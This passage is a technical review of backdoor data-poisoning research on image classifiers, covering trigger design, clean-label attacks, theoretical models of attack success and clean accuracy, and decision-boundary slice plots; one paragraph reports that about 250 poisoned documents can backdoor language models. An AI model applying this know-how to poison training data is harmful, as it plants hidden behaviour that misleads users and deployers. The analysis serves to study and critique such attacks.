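An all-to-one attack is the simplest to learn, because the trigger alone predicts the label of every altered example. With one source class, the attacker wants the network to respond to a combination, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. But if all the altered examples are stop signs labeled as speed-limit signs, the training objective doesn't determine the label of a warning sign with a yellow square, and the network may well classify it as a speed-limit sign too. Gu and colleagues tested these networks' triggers only on stop signs, so their results don't show whether this happens. If the training set also contained triggered warning signs with their correct label, training would penalize the network for treating the two signs alike.

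Shifting every class is harder, since the label then depends on both the trigger and the digit. A linear classifier cannot learn it at all with a single additive trigger. Let sᵢ(x) be the score of class i on a clean image x, and let vᵢ be the amount that the trigger adds to that score. If x is a correctly classified digit i, then sᵢ(x) > sᵢ₊₁(x), and the trigger can put class i + 1 ahead only if

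vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ > sᵢ(x) − sᵢ₊₁(x) > 0

So v₁ must be greater than v₀, v₂ greater than v₁, and so on up to v₉. But a triggered 9 must become a 0, which is impossible because it requires v₀ to be greater than v₉. Cinà and colleagues encountered this limit and gave each source class its own trigger. The digit network of Gu and colleagues is not linear, and one trigger worked for all classes, although the error on triggered images was about six times the highest error among the single-pair attacks.

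All these schemes leave visibly false labels in the training set, such as a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In *clean-label poisoning*, the labels stay correct. The attacker typically adds the trigger to training images that already belong to the target class and later applies it to images from other classes. This makes the backdoor harder to teach. The network can already predict the label from the sign's ordinary features, so training does little to link the trigger to that label. In a trained network, a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with a sticker has a loss of about 0.01, like any other clean example, whereas a mislabelled stop sign has a loss of 6.9.

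Clean-label attackers therefore have to make the ordinary features less useful. Abbasi and colleagues credit Turner, Tsipras and Madry with showing in 2019 how to do this with adversarial perturbations or synthetic images. If an image still looks like a speed-limit sign to a person but is hard for the network to recognise, the trigger becomes a helpful cue. Someone who checks the labels against the images will find no errors, but might notice that some of the images look slightly wrong.

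### What makes the exception easy or hard to learn

Cinà and colleagues plot the loss on triggered test images as β rises from 0 to 1, and call the result a backdoor learning curve. A steep fall means that the classifier learns the trigger even when the altered examples count for little. For models with a convex loss, which have no misleading local minima, the slope at β = 0 has a formula:

slope = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

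Here g_train is the gradient of the loss on the altered training examples, g_test is the gradient on triggered test images, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective. The loss falls quickly if a parameter change that reduces it on the altered training examples also reduces it on new triggered images, which is likely when they all share one trigger. If the penalty is the sum of squared parameters, regularisation adds 2λ to each diagonal entry of H. A larger λ makes H⁻¹ smaller, so the classifier learns the trigger more slowly, other things being equal.

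Experiments by Cinà and colleagues with linear and curved-boundary classifiers on two-class problems support this. The more flexible classifiers learned the trigger quickly while their loss on clean images stayed almost constant. Some strongly regularised support vector machines with curved boundaries had high clean accuracy and largely ignored the trigger, because they could fit the main task but not both the task and the exception. Fewer regularisation settings gave this result when the trigger was larger or more visible. Cinà and colleagues recommend that designers regularise as much as they can and accept a small loss of accuracy. This is sensible advice for small models, but a designer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell how much regularisation is enough.

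They also tested two sizes of pretrained ResNet, fine-tuned on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. They used a patterned overlay as the trigger and labeled each triggered image as the next class.

| Share of training set altered | Passes through the data | ResNet18: attack success | ResNet18: clean accuracy | ResNet50: attack success | ResNet50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% | 72.0% | 97.8% |
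| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

With 5% of the training set altered, using the larger network raised attack success by about 30 points, and training longer raised it by about 10. At 15%, both effects were much smaller. Clean accuracy barely changed between 5% and 15%, but the comparison included no model trained only on unaltered images, so the effect of the first 5% on clean accuracy is unknown.

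The learning slope is a poor predictor of attack success in these networks. Cinà and colleagues rescale it so that 1 is the steepest possible value. After 10 training passes, the smaller network scored 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, even though attack success rose from 41.6% to 88.0% between them. The formula worked well for convex models, but for networks they had to replace it with an approximation that produces nearly identical scores.

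The 2023 *SoK* paper examines the trigger more broadly, using four networks and three image datasets. The tests altered 0.5% to 2% of the whole training set, using square patches with sides 4% to 8% as long as the image's. Most of each network was pretrained and kept fixed. The main finding is that patch size affected attack success more than the poisoning rate did. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, for example, attack success on a ResNet rose from 40% to over 90% when the patch's side grew from 6% to 8% of the image's. The comparison is reasonably fair within the tested range because the poisoning rate and the patch's area each varied by a factor of four.

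No patch position or colour worked best on every dataset. Small patches worked better in the corners than in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they worked only in the middle. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image did almost nothing. The corner is already black, so the patch gives the altered examples no new feature that could account for their labels.

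The network must also be able to represent the trigger. When only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, could change during training, attack success was close to zero, and it rose when more layers could change. The paper concludes that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. It also suggests that large networks are more vulnerable because they can learn more patterns. The ResNet results agree with this, but the four networks differ in design as well as size. The paper notes that AlexNet's resistance may also come from where it randomly switches off neurons during training.

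Faint triggers that covered the whole image needed more altered examples than the patch did. With 2% of the training set altered, the patch reached 99% success, a faint pattern made separately for each image reached 90%, and a slight warp reached 59%. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most cases and by about 2 points for a ResNet on TinyImageNet. The drop grew with the poisoning rate.

The number of poisoned examples may be a better measure of how much poison an attack needs than their percentage of the training set. In the linear example with the blank pixel, extra clean images would exert no pull on the trigger's weight, however many were added. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for language models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion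 parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The main test made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to image classifiers.

### Whether examples near the boundary count for more

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, argue that the position of the altered examples matters more than their number. They report attack success rates above 90% in most tests after altering 0.01% of the training set, which is five images for CIFAR-10. They reason that few training examples lie between two classes, so a relabelled example there moves the boundary much further than one from the middle of a class.

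They define the region between two classes in terms of features. If m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the classes, the region contains every feature vector z with

|⟨z − (m₁ + m₂)/2, m₁ − m₂⟩| ≤ ε

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ε sets the width. They then claim that k relabelled examples from this band are enough to give the target label to nearly all of it, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in k, while the loss of clean accuracy grows only in proportion to k/N, where N is the size of the training set.

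The proof starts with a point z in the band, where the target class's score is at most ε below the source class's before poisoning. Each of the k altered examples shifts this gap by at most B, and by an average of a > 0 in the target's favor. If the shifts are independent, then by Hoeffding's inequality they total at least ka/2 with probability at least 1 − exp(−ka²/8B²). So when ka/2 is larger than ε, z gets the target label with at least that probability.

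Several of these assumptions are doubtful for a neural network. Feng and colleagues assume a linear classifier on top of the features and a strongly convex loss. They concede that strong convexity is a strong assumption, which they make to keep the analysis tractable. Independence is also doubtful, because the altered examples share a trigger and, in the version with false labels, a label, and training fits the model to all of them together. The band lies along the decision boundary if the classifier assigns each input to the nearest class average, but a linear classifier does not have to do that.

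The proof relies mainly on the assumption that a is positive. This amounts to assuming what needs to be explained, that altered examples push the boundary in the attacker's direction. The proof also never compares examples near the boundary with examples further away. The width ε enters only as the distance that z has to travel, so the proof shows that points near the boundary are easy to flip, but not that training examples near the boundary do more to flip them. With the usual loss, the immediate pull of a relabelled example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of its new label. For two classes, 1 − p is about 0.5 at the boundary and nearly 1 deep inside the wrong class, so the deeper example pulls harder at first. A boundary example could still have more effect if the loss curves less in its direction, but the proof uses one curvature bound for all examples.

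The guarantee is also weaker than the reported results. Since a cannot exceed B, the exponent is at most k/8, so the theorem can guarantee 95% success only with about 24 or more examples. Feng and colleagues report that five to ten were enough. A lower bound can be loose, so their results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain why so few examples were enough.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the poisoned examples' distance from the decision boundary. Feng and colleagues optimise their trigger to bring the features of all triggered images close together, which would give even five altered examples a strong common cue at any distance. Their ablation tests vary the trigger's strength and the amount of data used to compute it, but not the distance to the boundary. The results tables also omit the baseline ASR, which is especially important for an optimised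 trigger. The claim that the attack lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.5% is wrong for convolutional networks on TinyImageNet, which lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points. If the loss grew in proportion to k/N, poisoning 0.01% of the training set should not have lowered accuracy that much, so either the theory fails there or something else differed between the clean and poisoned runs.

He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, also favour examples near the boundary, but for nearly the opposite reason, which is to change the boundary as little as possible. When they chose random CIFAR-10 images to alter, most came from near the centre of their own class. After training, the altered images formed a cluster apart from the clean images of the target class. The closer an image had been to the centre of its own class, the further it tended to end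 up from the centre of the target class. They use a simple two-class model to explain why boundary examples would stand out less.

The two papers can both be right about which examples suit an attacker, since an image that is almost in the target region needs only a small local change to enter it. That would explain why the attack loses little clean accuracy and needs few altered examples, even if images near the boundary have no special leverage. Testing for leverage would require relabeling equal numbers of boundary and interior images, giving them the same trigger, and measuring how far the boundary moves in each case.

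## Why clean accuracy barely moves: models that can be solved exactly

Feng and colleagues had to assume that altered examples push the decision boundary in the attacker's favour. In a simple enough model, one can derive this from an exact formula for the trained weights, which also gives the clean accuracy and the ASR.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve a model with two classes of equal size. The inputs in each class form a Gaussian cloud, meaning they follow a bell curve in every direction. The source class is centred at μ and the target class at −μ, and both clouds have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix Σ. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, adds the trigger αv to each of those inputs and relabels them as the target class. Here v is a vector of length 1 and α is the strength of the trigger. Since the source class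 is half of the data, the attacker alters π/2 of the training set. At test time, the attacker adds the same αv to new inputs from the source class.

Two numbers describe the geometry:

Signal strength: S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

Trigger size: T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ puts distances in units of the noise within a class. S is the distance from the centre of a class to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations, and αT is how far the trigger moves an input, in the same units. (T here is a number, not the triggered input T(x).) If v is a principal axis of the cloud, along which the inputs have standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, so the same α moves an input more standard deviations in a direction where the inputs vary little. Seddik and Seddik say at one point that T is large where the data already vary, but this contradicts their formula.

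Without poisoning, the best possible accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For S = 2 this is 97.7%. If the trigger is orthogonal to the signal, meaning that μᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0, it moves inputs parallel to the clean boundary. The clean model is then no more likely to misclassify them than before, so the baseline ASR is the ordinary error rate, 2.3%. A trigger that pointed partly towards the target class would carry inputs across the clean model's boundary too. Seddik and Seddik don't count that as a backdoor, and they state their main results for orthogonal triggers.

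### Why the gains and losses cancel

The linear version of the model computes a score, f(x) = wᵀx + c, and assigns an input to the source class if its score is positive. Training fits w and c by least squares to scores of +1 for source-labelled examples and −1 for target-labelled examples. On clean data, c is 0 and the boundary runs midway between the two centres. The poisoned examples are all labelled −1, so they lower c, which moves the boundary slightly towards the source class.

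With S = 2, π = 2% and a weak trigger, it moves by about 0.05 standard deviations. Some source inputs are now on the wrong side, which costs that class about 0.27 points of accuracy. But some target inputs that used to fall just beyond the boundary are now on the right side, and the target class gains about 0.27 points. The two bell curves have the same height at the midpoint, so a small shift loses as many source inputs as it recovers target inputs. What remains is

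clean accuracy = Φ(S) + O(π²)

where O(π²) stands for a change that shrinks with the square of π. For a given trigger, halving the poison cuts the loss to about a quarter.

In the Gaussian model, the clean boundary already maximizes clean accuracy, so the slope of accuracy there is zero and a small shift in the boundary lowers accuracy only to second order. The same reasoning applies to other data, as long as the classifier is close to the best accuracy it could reach on clean inputs. A classifier further from its optimum could gain or lose accuracy in direct proportion to the amount of poison.

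The cancellation also holds only for the average over both classes. Accuracy on each class changes in proportion to π, and the theory predicts that the target class gains accuracy. In the road-sign networks of Gu and colleagues, the target class lost between 3.6 and 12 points, so the shift in this model can't be the main cause of that loss.

### How strong a trigger the linear model needs

As π shrinks and the trigger grows stronger, the ASR comes to depend on a single quantity, e = πα²T², which Seddik and Seddik call the trigger energy:

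ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2))

The strength α is squared because the trigger affects both training and testing. During training, the poisoned examples give w a negative component along the trigger direction, proportional to πα. At test time, the trigger moves the input a distance α in that direction, which lowers the score by an amount proportional to πα².

For example, when S = 2 and T = 1, clean source inputs have an average score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average is 2 standard deviations above zero. The training target for poisoned examples is −1, which is 2.5 standard deviations below zero. The distance from the average to the target is therefore 4.5 standard deviations, or (1 + 2S²)/S, and the trigger covers a fraction e/(e + 2) of it. The ASR rises from a baseline of 2.3% to about 60% at e = 2 and 91.5% at e = 6. It cannot exceed 99.4% because, even with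 an unlimited trigger, the spread of the scores leaves 0.6% of triggered inputs above zero.

The formula above is a limit, but Seddik and Seddik also give exact weights for any amount of poison. For π = 2%, which is 1% of the whole training set, they lead to these figures:

| Trigger strength α | Trigger energy e | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0 | 97.72% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 97.70% | 2.9% |
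| 10 | 2 | 97.44% | 60.7% |
| 17.3 | 6 | 97.52% | 91.4% |

The largest loss of clean accuracy is 0.28 points, near e = 2, where the model puts the most weight on the trigger direction. Clean inputs vary in that direction too, so the extra weight adds noise to their scores. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy this high has a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the loss is a little under two standard errors.

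This part of the loss is proportional to π²α² when the trigger is weak, but an attacker who uses less poison needs a stronger trigger to get the same ASR. Halving π and raising α to keep e at 2 only halves the loss. The loss is therefore of order π² for a fixed trigger, but roughly proportional to π for a fixed ASR. Both are small at the poisoning rates that matter, though the loss is slightly larger than Seddik and Seddik suggest.

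### When the model learns the trigger as a feature

A linear model can only reweight the inputs it receives. Much the same is true of a neural network whose internal features barely move from their random starting values, which theorists call *lazy* training. Networks normally learn new features as they train. Seddik and Seddik represent this with one extra term, the square of a single feature:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

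After training on clean data, β is zero, so the extra term has no effect. If the feature direction u lines up with the trigger, poisoning makes β negative in proportion to πα²T², and the squared term becomes a trigger detector. On a triggered input, (uᵀx)² is about α²T², so the score falls in proportion to πα⁴T⁴. On a clean input, the squared feature averages 1, and an adjustment to c offsets most of its effect.

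If ϱ = πα⁴T⁴, the limiting formula becomes

ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · ϱ/(ϱ + 4))

The baseline and the ceiling are the same as before, and the clean accuracy still has no term proportional to π when the trigger is fixed. What changes is the price of using less poison. To keep e constant, α must grow as 1/√π, but to keep ϱ constant it only has to grow as the fourth root of 1/π. With S = 2 and T = 1, the required strengths are:

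| Share of source class poisoned | ASR | α, linear model | α, with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 14.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 141 | 14.1 |
| 1% | 91.5% | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.01% | 91.5% | 245 | 18.6 |

Using 100 times less poison requires a trigger 10 times stronger in the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning. The table uses the limiting formulas, which slightly overestimate at 1%, giving 60% for the first entry in the last column where the exact formula gives about 54%. The centres of the two classes are 4 standard deviations apart, so the linear model needs a trigger several times larger than that distance.

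Seddik and Seddik conclude that an auditor who estimates the required trigger from a linear model will overestimate it, by a factor of 10 in the 0.01% rows for an ASR of 60%. This is a fair warning about linear estimates, but the exact factor is specific to this one neuron. The squared term also responds to a trigger subtracted from the input instead of added, which a network of ordinary neurons does not necessarily do.

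The weakest step is that Seddik and Seddik choose u themselves, as the direction that overlaps most with the trigger. They also trained u as a check, for S = 1.5 and π = 10%. The learned direction had 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger at αT = 4, but only 64% at αT = 16. Partial overlap may be enough, because they estimate that the detector dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% at π = 1% and 10% at π = 0.01%. In an input space with many dimensions, a fixed random direction would overlap far less, and the model would behave like the linear one.

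### The image experiments

For the image tests, Seddik and Seddik took two classes from each of three image sets: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated the centres and covariance of each pair and drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. As π rose from 1% to 36%, the required strength closely followed the predicted powers of π, about −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the model with the squared feature. This shows that the formulas hold for finite samples, but it is little evidence about images, because the training points were not images.

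They also trained a neural network twice on each dataset, once with frozen features and once with trainable features. The network with trainable features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate they tried. This is better evidence that the difference isn't limited to the single neuron.

Their table of accuracies is harder to interpret. On MNIST, with π = 1% and α = 1, the ASR was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, whereas the theory predicts it should be the same for both models. A model that gets 15% of clean inputs wrong would probably assign about 15% of source inputs to the target class without any trigger, so the attack on the second model seems to have had no effect. The two models evidently differed in more than their ability to detect a trigger. Clean accuracy stayed level as π rose from 1% to 5%, though the table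 has no row for a model trained without poison.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly depends on the size of its training set, but the two results only partly match. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the training set grows 20-fold, the poisoned fraction π falls 20-fold, and the theory requires a trigger about 2.1 times stronger. A linear model would require one 4.5 times stronger, so feature learning reduces the required increase but doesn't remove it. The language-model experiments didn't strengthen the trigger to compensate for the larger training set.

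### Strengthening only the training trigger

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, find that a stronger trigger in the training examples can hurt the attacker, whereas in the cases so far a stronger trigger has always helped. They vary only the strength of the training trigger and keep the test trigger fixed, because an attacker can alter training pictures freely but faces physical limits on the test trigger, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign.

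They study linear classifiers with a penalty λ on large weights, using two Gaussian classes like those of Seddik and Seddik. But here the number of input dimensions p is comparable to the number of training examples n, so chance patterns in the training set affect the result. They define the poisoning rate φ as a share of the whole training set, so φ equals π/2 in the earlier notation.

For the squared loss, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger direction has the form Aα/(B + Cα²), where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. As α grows, the weight rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. If the training triggers are very strong, a small weight is enough to give the poisoned examples their assigned label. With such a small weight, a weaker trigger at test time hardly changes the score. Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight also peaks under other common losses, including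 the logistic loss, where examples that the model already classifies confidently have almost no effect on training.

The peak for the squared loss is at

α*² = (1 + τm) / (τφq(1 + τ(1 − φ)m))

with m = μᵀRμ, q = vᵀRv and R = (λI + τΣ)⁻¹. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the penalty, the covariance and the ratio p/n, but not on the trigger. When n is much larger than p and the penalty is negligible, τ approaches 1, m becomes S² and q becomes T². For small φ the formula then reduces to α*² = 1/(φT²), which is the same as e = 2.

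That lets us compare the two theories directly. With S = 2 and a starting trigger of e = 2, the ASR is about 60%. In the middle column below, the attacker changes the trigger in both training and testing, as Seddik and Seddik assume. In the last column, the attacker changes only the training trigger.

| Training trigger, relative to α* | ASR if the test trigger changes too | ASR if the test trigger stays at α* |
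|---|---|---|
| Half | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| Same | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Double | 94.5% | 42.1% |
| Four times | 98.7% | 17.3% |

If r is the number in the first column, the trigger covers a fraction r²/(1 + r²) of the distance in the middle column and r/(1 + r²) in the last. The two papers' results therefore agree on the linear model. Beyond the peak, doubling the training trigger always reduces its weight, but in the middle column the stronger test trigger more than makes up for this.

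More poison can backfire in a similar way. Flynn and colleagues show that raising φ increases the weight on the trigger direction when the training trigger is weak, but decreases it when the trigger is strong enough.

They also find that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. At α = 0, the altered examples are mislabelled source inputs in the middle of the source cloud, and they weaken what the classifier learns about the difference between the classes. A strong trigger moves them away from the clean data, so they interfere less, and what the classifier learns about the clean task approaches what it would have learned without them.

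This improvement depends on the limited size of the training set. With unlimited data, weakening all the useful weights by the same factor would leave every predicted label unchanged. With limited data, the weights also contain random error, which matters more when the useful part is weak. For logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes, with p/n about 0.32 and 5% of the whole set poisoned, Flynn and colleagues attribute 19.7% of the variance in the scores to this error and less than 0.5% to the trigger.

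To see whether a deep network behaves similarly, they trained a ResNet-18 on the same two classes, again poisoning 5% of the whole set, with a 2 × 2 pixel patch in the corner as the trigger. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, while the ASR peaked and then declined. With that many runs, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the experiment covers only one architecture and two classes, and the proofs don't cover deep networks.

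In the squared-loss model, the most damaging trigger direction for a given α is the one in which the inputs vary least, because q is largest there. The ResNet-18 was also most vulnerable along low-variance directions. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, since a small variance means a large T. In their experiments with fitted Gaussians, however, they used the direction of greatest variance, which by that formula gives the attacker the least effect for a given α.

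### Bounds that don't depend on one classifier

The results above rely on particular models. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive bounds that apply to any learning algorithm, as long as one knows how well it fits the poisoned data. The attacker adds a fixed trigger η to a share ρ of the whole training set, drawn from both classes, and gives all of those examples the target label. If r is the poisoned model's average loss on new data with the same mixture of clean and triggered inputs, then

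loss on clean inputs ≤ r/(1 − ρ) + C(h/(1 − ρ))ᵃ

loss on triggered inputs ≤ r/ρ + C(h/ρ)ᵃ

The constants C and a depend on the loss function. The overlap h is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class centre along the trigger direction, using the larger of the two classes' values. The bounds also require the trigger to be long enough if it points along the line between the two class centres.

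The first term in each bound comes from averaging. Suppose that r is 0.01 and ρ is 5%. Since 95% of the mixture is clean, the first term is at most 0.0105 for clean inputs, but it could be as high as 0.2 for triggered ones. A learner that does well on the whole mixture has to do well on clean inputs, because they make up most of it. This is a second reason clean accuracy barely moves, and it doesn't require Gaussian data. The overlap term adds to the loss if clean inputs occur where the triggered ones land, since the learner then has to give similar inputs different labels. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that some of this loss is unavoidable when clean inputs are common in that area.

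For Gaussian data, the overlap shrinks very quickly as the trigger gets longer. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number of examples n grows, the poisoned model's loss on both clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant multiple of a clean model's loss. A trigger in the direction of least variance then needs a squared length of order ln n. This threshold rises with n because a clean model keeps improving, but the rise is slow. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples increases the required length by about 22%.

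If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length is enough. The blank corner of MNIST images is such a direction, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why faint triggers can work on images. But this result assumes unlimited data and a learner flexible enough to use an arbitrarily small difference. In the model of Flynn and colleagues, q equals 1/λ in a direction without variation. A trigger much shorter than √(λ/φ) then has little effect, so an ordinary penalty on large weights sets a minimum length for an effective trigger.

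The experiments give stronger evidence for the role of trigger size than for that of direction. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a corner patch as the trigger. When they raised the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255, the share of triggered images assigned the target label rose from 87% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%.

In their simulation, the model made the fewest errors on triggered inputs when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance. But that direction was also perpendicular to the line between the class centres, so either property could explain the result. They also show that a warp and two other attacks change low-variance dimensions more than the BadNets patch does. They treat this as confirmation that those attacks are more effective, but it only shows where the changes are. In the 2023 *SoK* tests, a warp succeeded much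 less often than a patch.

Wang and colleagues hold the poisoned share ρ fixed as n grows and leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero. Seddik and Seddik answer that question for their own model, but there is no comparably general result for other learners.

### What Gaussian data and simple models leave out

The broad pattern still holds on real images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simple classifiers, including a linear support vector machine and a random forest, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every backdoor test. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on MNIST. The largest drop on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for the linear support vector machine at a 20% poisoning rate.

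The theories leave out several things that could change the numbers. In all three, the trigger adds the same vector to every input, but a patch replaces pixels, so the change it makes depends on what was there before. The change a warp makes depends even more on the picture. A Gaussian class also has a single centre, whereas a class of photographs may contain several different groups, such as cars seen from the front and from the side. An average over the class could then hide a group that is much closer to the target class than the others.

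With ten classes, clean accuracy depends on many boundaries, and the exact cancellation between two equal bell curves no longer applies. The more general argument, that small shifts around an optimum reduce accuracy only slightly, still applies. But it doesn't quantify the loss, and a real network may not be near its optimum.

Training is also much simpler than in a deep network. Seddik and Seddik give the model unlimited data and solve for its weights directly, and Flynn and colleagues prove their results for losses with a single minimum. A deep network has many possible solutions, and the one it reaches depends on its starting weights and the order of the examples. A deep network can also combine features, so a sticker might have a large effect on a stop sign and hardly any on a warning sign. In a linear model, adding a given trigger changes the score by the same amount whatever the picture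 shows. The squared feature lets the effect vary with the picture, but only in one fixed way. The boundary in these theories is a flat surface or a parabola, so the theories can't describe the more complicated decision regions that a deep network may form around clean inputs.

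## How a decision boundary is drawn in two dimensions

The boundaries of the linear and quadratic models can be written as equations. Nobody can usefully do this for a deep network, so researchers run the network on many inputs and see where the label changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but a plot on a page can show only two. Researchers also can't test every possible image, because even if each value could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2³⁰⁷² images, a number with 925 digits.

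Any picture of the boundary therefore leaves out nearly all of it, and the methods differ in which part they keep. A *slice plot* shows the classifier's labels on a flat plane through input space. A *decision map* arranges a set of images on the page, then computes an artificial image for every position between them.

### Cutting a flat slice

*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) describes a slice plot that needs only the classifier's labels. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same construction in more detail.

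It starts with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, such as pictures of an airplane, a frog and a bird. Three points that don't lie on one line determine a plane. The differences between them give two arrows that lie in it:

v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁

These arrows usually don't meet at a right angle, so a plot that used them as axes would be skewed. The Gram–Schmidt procedure fixes this by subtracting from v₂ the part that runs along v₁, then scaling both arrows to length 1:

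e₁ = v₁ / ‖v₁‖

u = v₂ − ⟨v₂, e₁⟩ e₁

e₂ = u / ‖u‖

Each position (p, q) on the page now stands for one point in input space:

x(p, q) = x₁ + p e₁ + q e₂

The first image is at (0, 0), the second at (‖v₁‖, 0) and the third at (⟨v₂, e₁⟩, ‖u‖). The plotter lays a square grid over the page, computes x(p, q) for each grid point and rearranges its 3,072 numbers into a picture. The classifier labels that picture, and the plotter colours the grid point by label. The boundary appears wherever two colours meet. Somepalli and colleagues use 2,500 points per plane when they measure how similar two models are, which would be a 50-by-50 grid.

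Somepalli and colleagues print a single formula for these steps, but it leaves out x₁ and multiplies v₁ by its own squared length. Taken literally, it describes a plane through the all-zero image instead of the three photographs. Their text makes clear that they mean the plane through the photographs. The steps above follow Su and colleagues' version.

The points inside the triangle formed by the three images are weighted averages of them and look like multiple exposures. Points outside the triangle may have pixel values that no image can have. For example, if a pixel is 0.9 in x₁ and 0.2 in x₂, moving away from x₂ by the same distance beyond x₁ gives 1.6, but the brightest possible value is 1. The classifier still returns a label for such a point. Somepalli and colleagues extend the frame beyond the images by only about a tenth in each direction. Su and colleagues count that frame as a factor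 of 1 and use a factor of 5, so much more of their plot lies outside the triangle.

Distances between points in a slice are true distances, because the axes are perpendicular and have the same scale. But the plotted distance from an image to the boundary can be badly misleading, because the nearest boundary point is almost never in the plane. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, is flat. If the shortest arrow from the image to the boundary is projected onto a random plane, its length typically shrinks to about √(2/3072), or 2.6%, of the original, so the boundary would look about 39 times further away in that plane than it is. The grid also limits the detail. With 50 points across a frame 1.2 times as wide as the distance between two images, neighbouring points are about 2.4% of that distance apart, and the plot can miss a region narrower than that.

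### Which plane to cut

The planes go through real images because random planes show very little. Somepalli and colleagues also plotted planes through CIFAR-10 images whose pixels they had shuffled, and found large, smooth regions with few features. They support this with a theorem. Suppose a network's output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L/√n per unit of distance, where n is the number of input dimensions. For an image of uniformly random pixels, the output is then within δ of its median value with probability at least

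1 − L exp(−2πnδ²/L²) / (πδ√n)

For n = 3,072, L = 5 and δ = 0.1, this is more than 99.98%, so the output would be nearly constant over almost all of input space.

However, real classifiers may be too steep for the theorem to be useful. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6 brightness levels out of 255 is a change of length 1. If a change this small can take a class probability from near 0 to near 1, as adversarial perturbations often can, L must be at least about 55. The formula then gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The plots of shuffled images are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Neither the plots nor the theorem rules out a backdoor far from ordinary images, because a region can be a tiny share of input space and still contain every triggered photograph.

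One can also choose a plane that passes close to the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) start from one correctly classified image and search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. They then search for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on, up to 50 directions in some measurements. Two of these directions can serve as the axes of a slice. In another version, they use one direction as the horizontal axis and a Gram–Schmidt step to tilt the plane so that it includes the furthest boundary point they found by sampling between the directions. They shade the parts of the plot where pixel values are out of range.

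The boundary looks close to the image in these slices because the method searches for places where it is close. A slice through three photographs of different classes mostly shows how the network divides the space between them. Both kinds of slice can accurately show the same network, and the difference between them is not evidence of whether the network is robust.

### Slices of networks without a backdoor

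An odd shape in a slice is only informative if clean networks don't produce it too. Somepalli and colleagues trained the same architectures repeatedly on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and compared the slices. Their score is the share of grid points to which two networks give the same label, averaged over 500 planes. These are the results for the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent:

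| Network | Test accuracy | Agreement on slice points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% |

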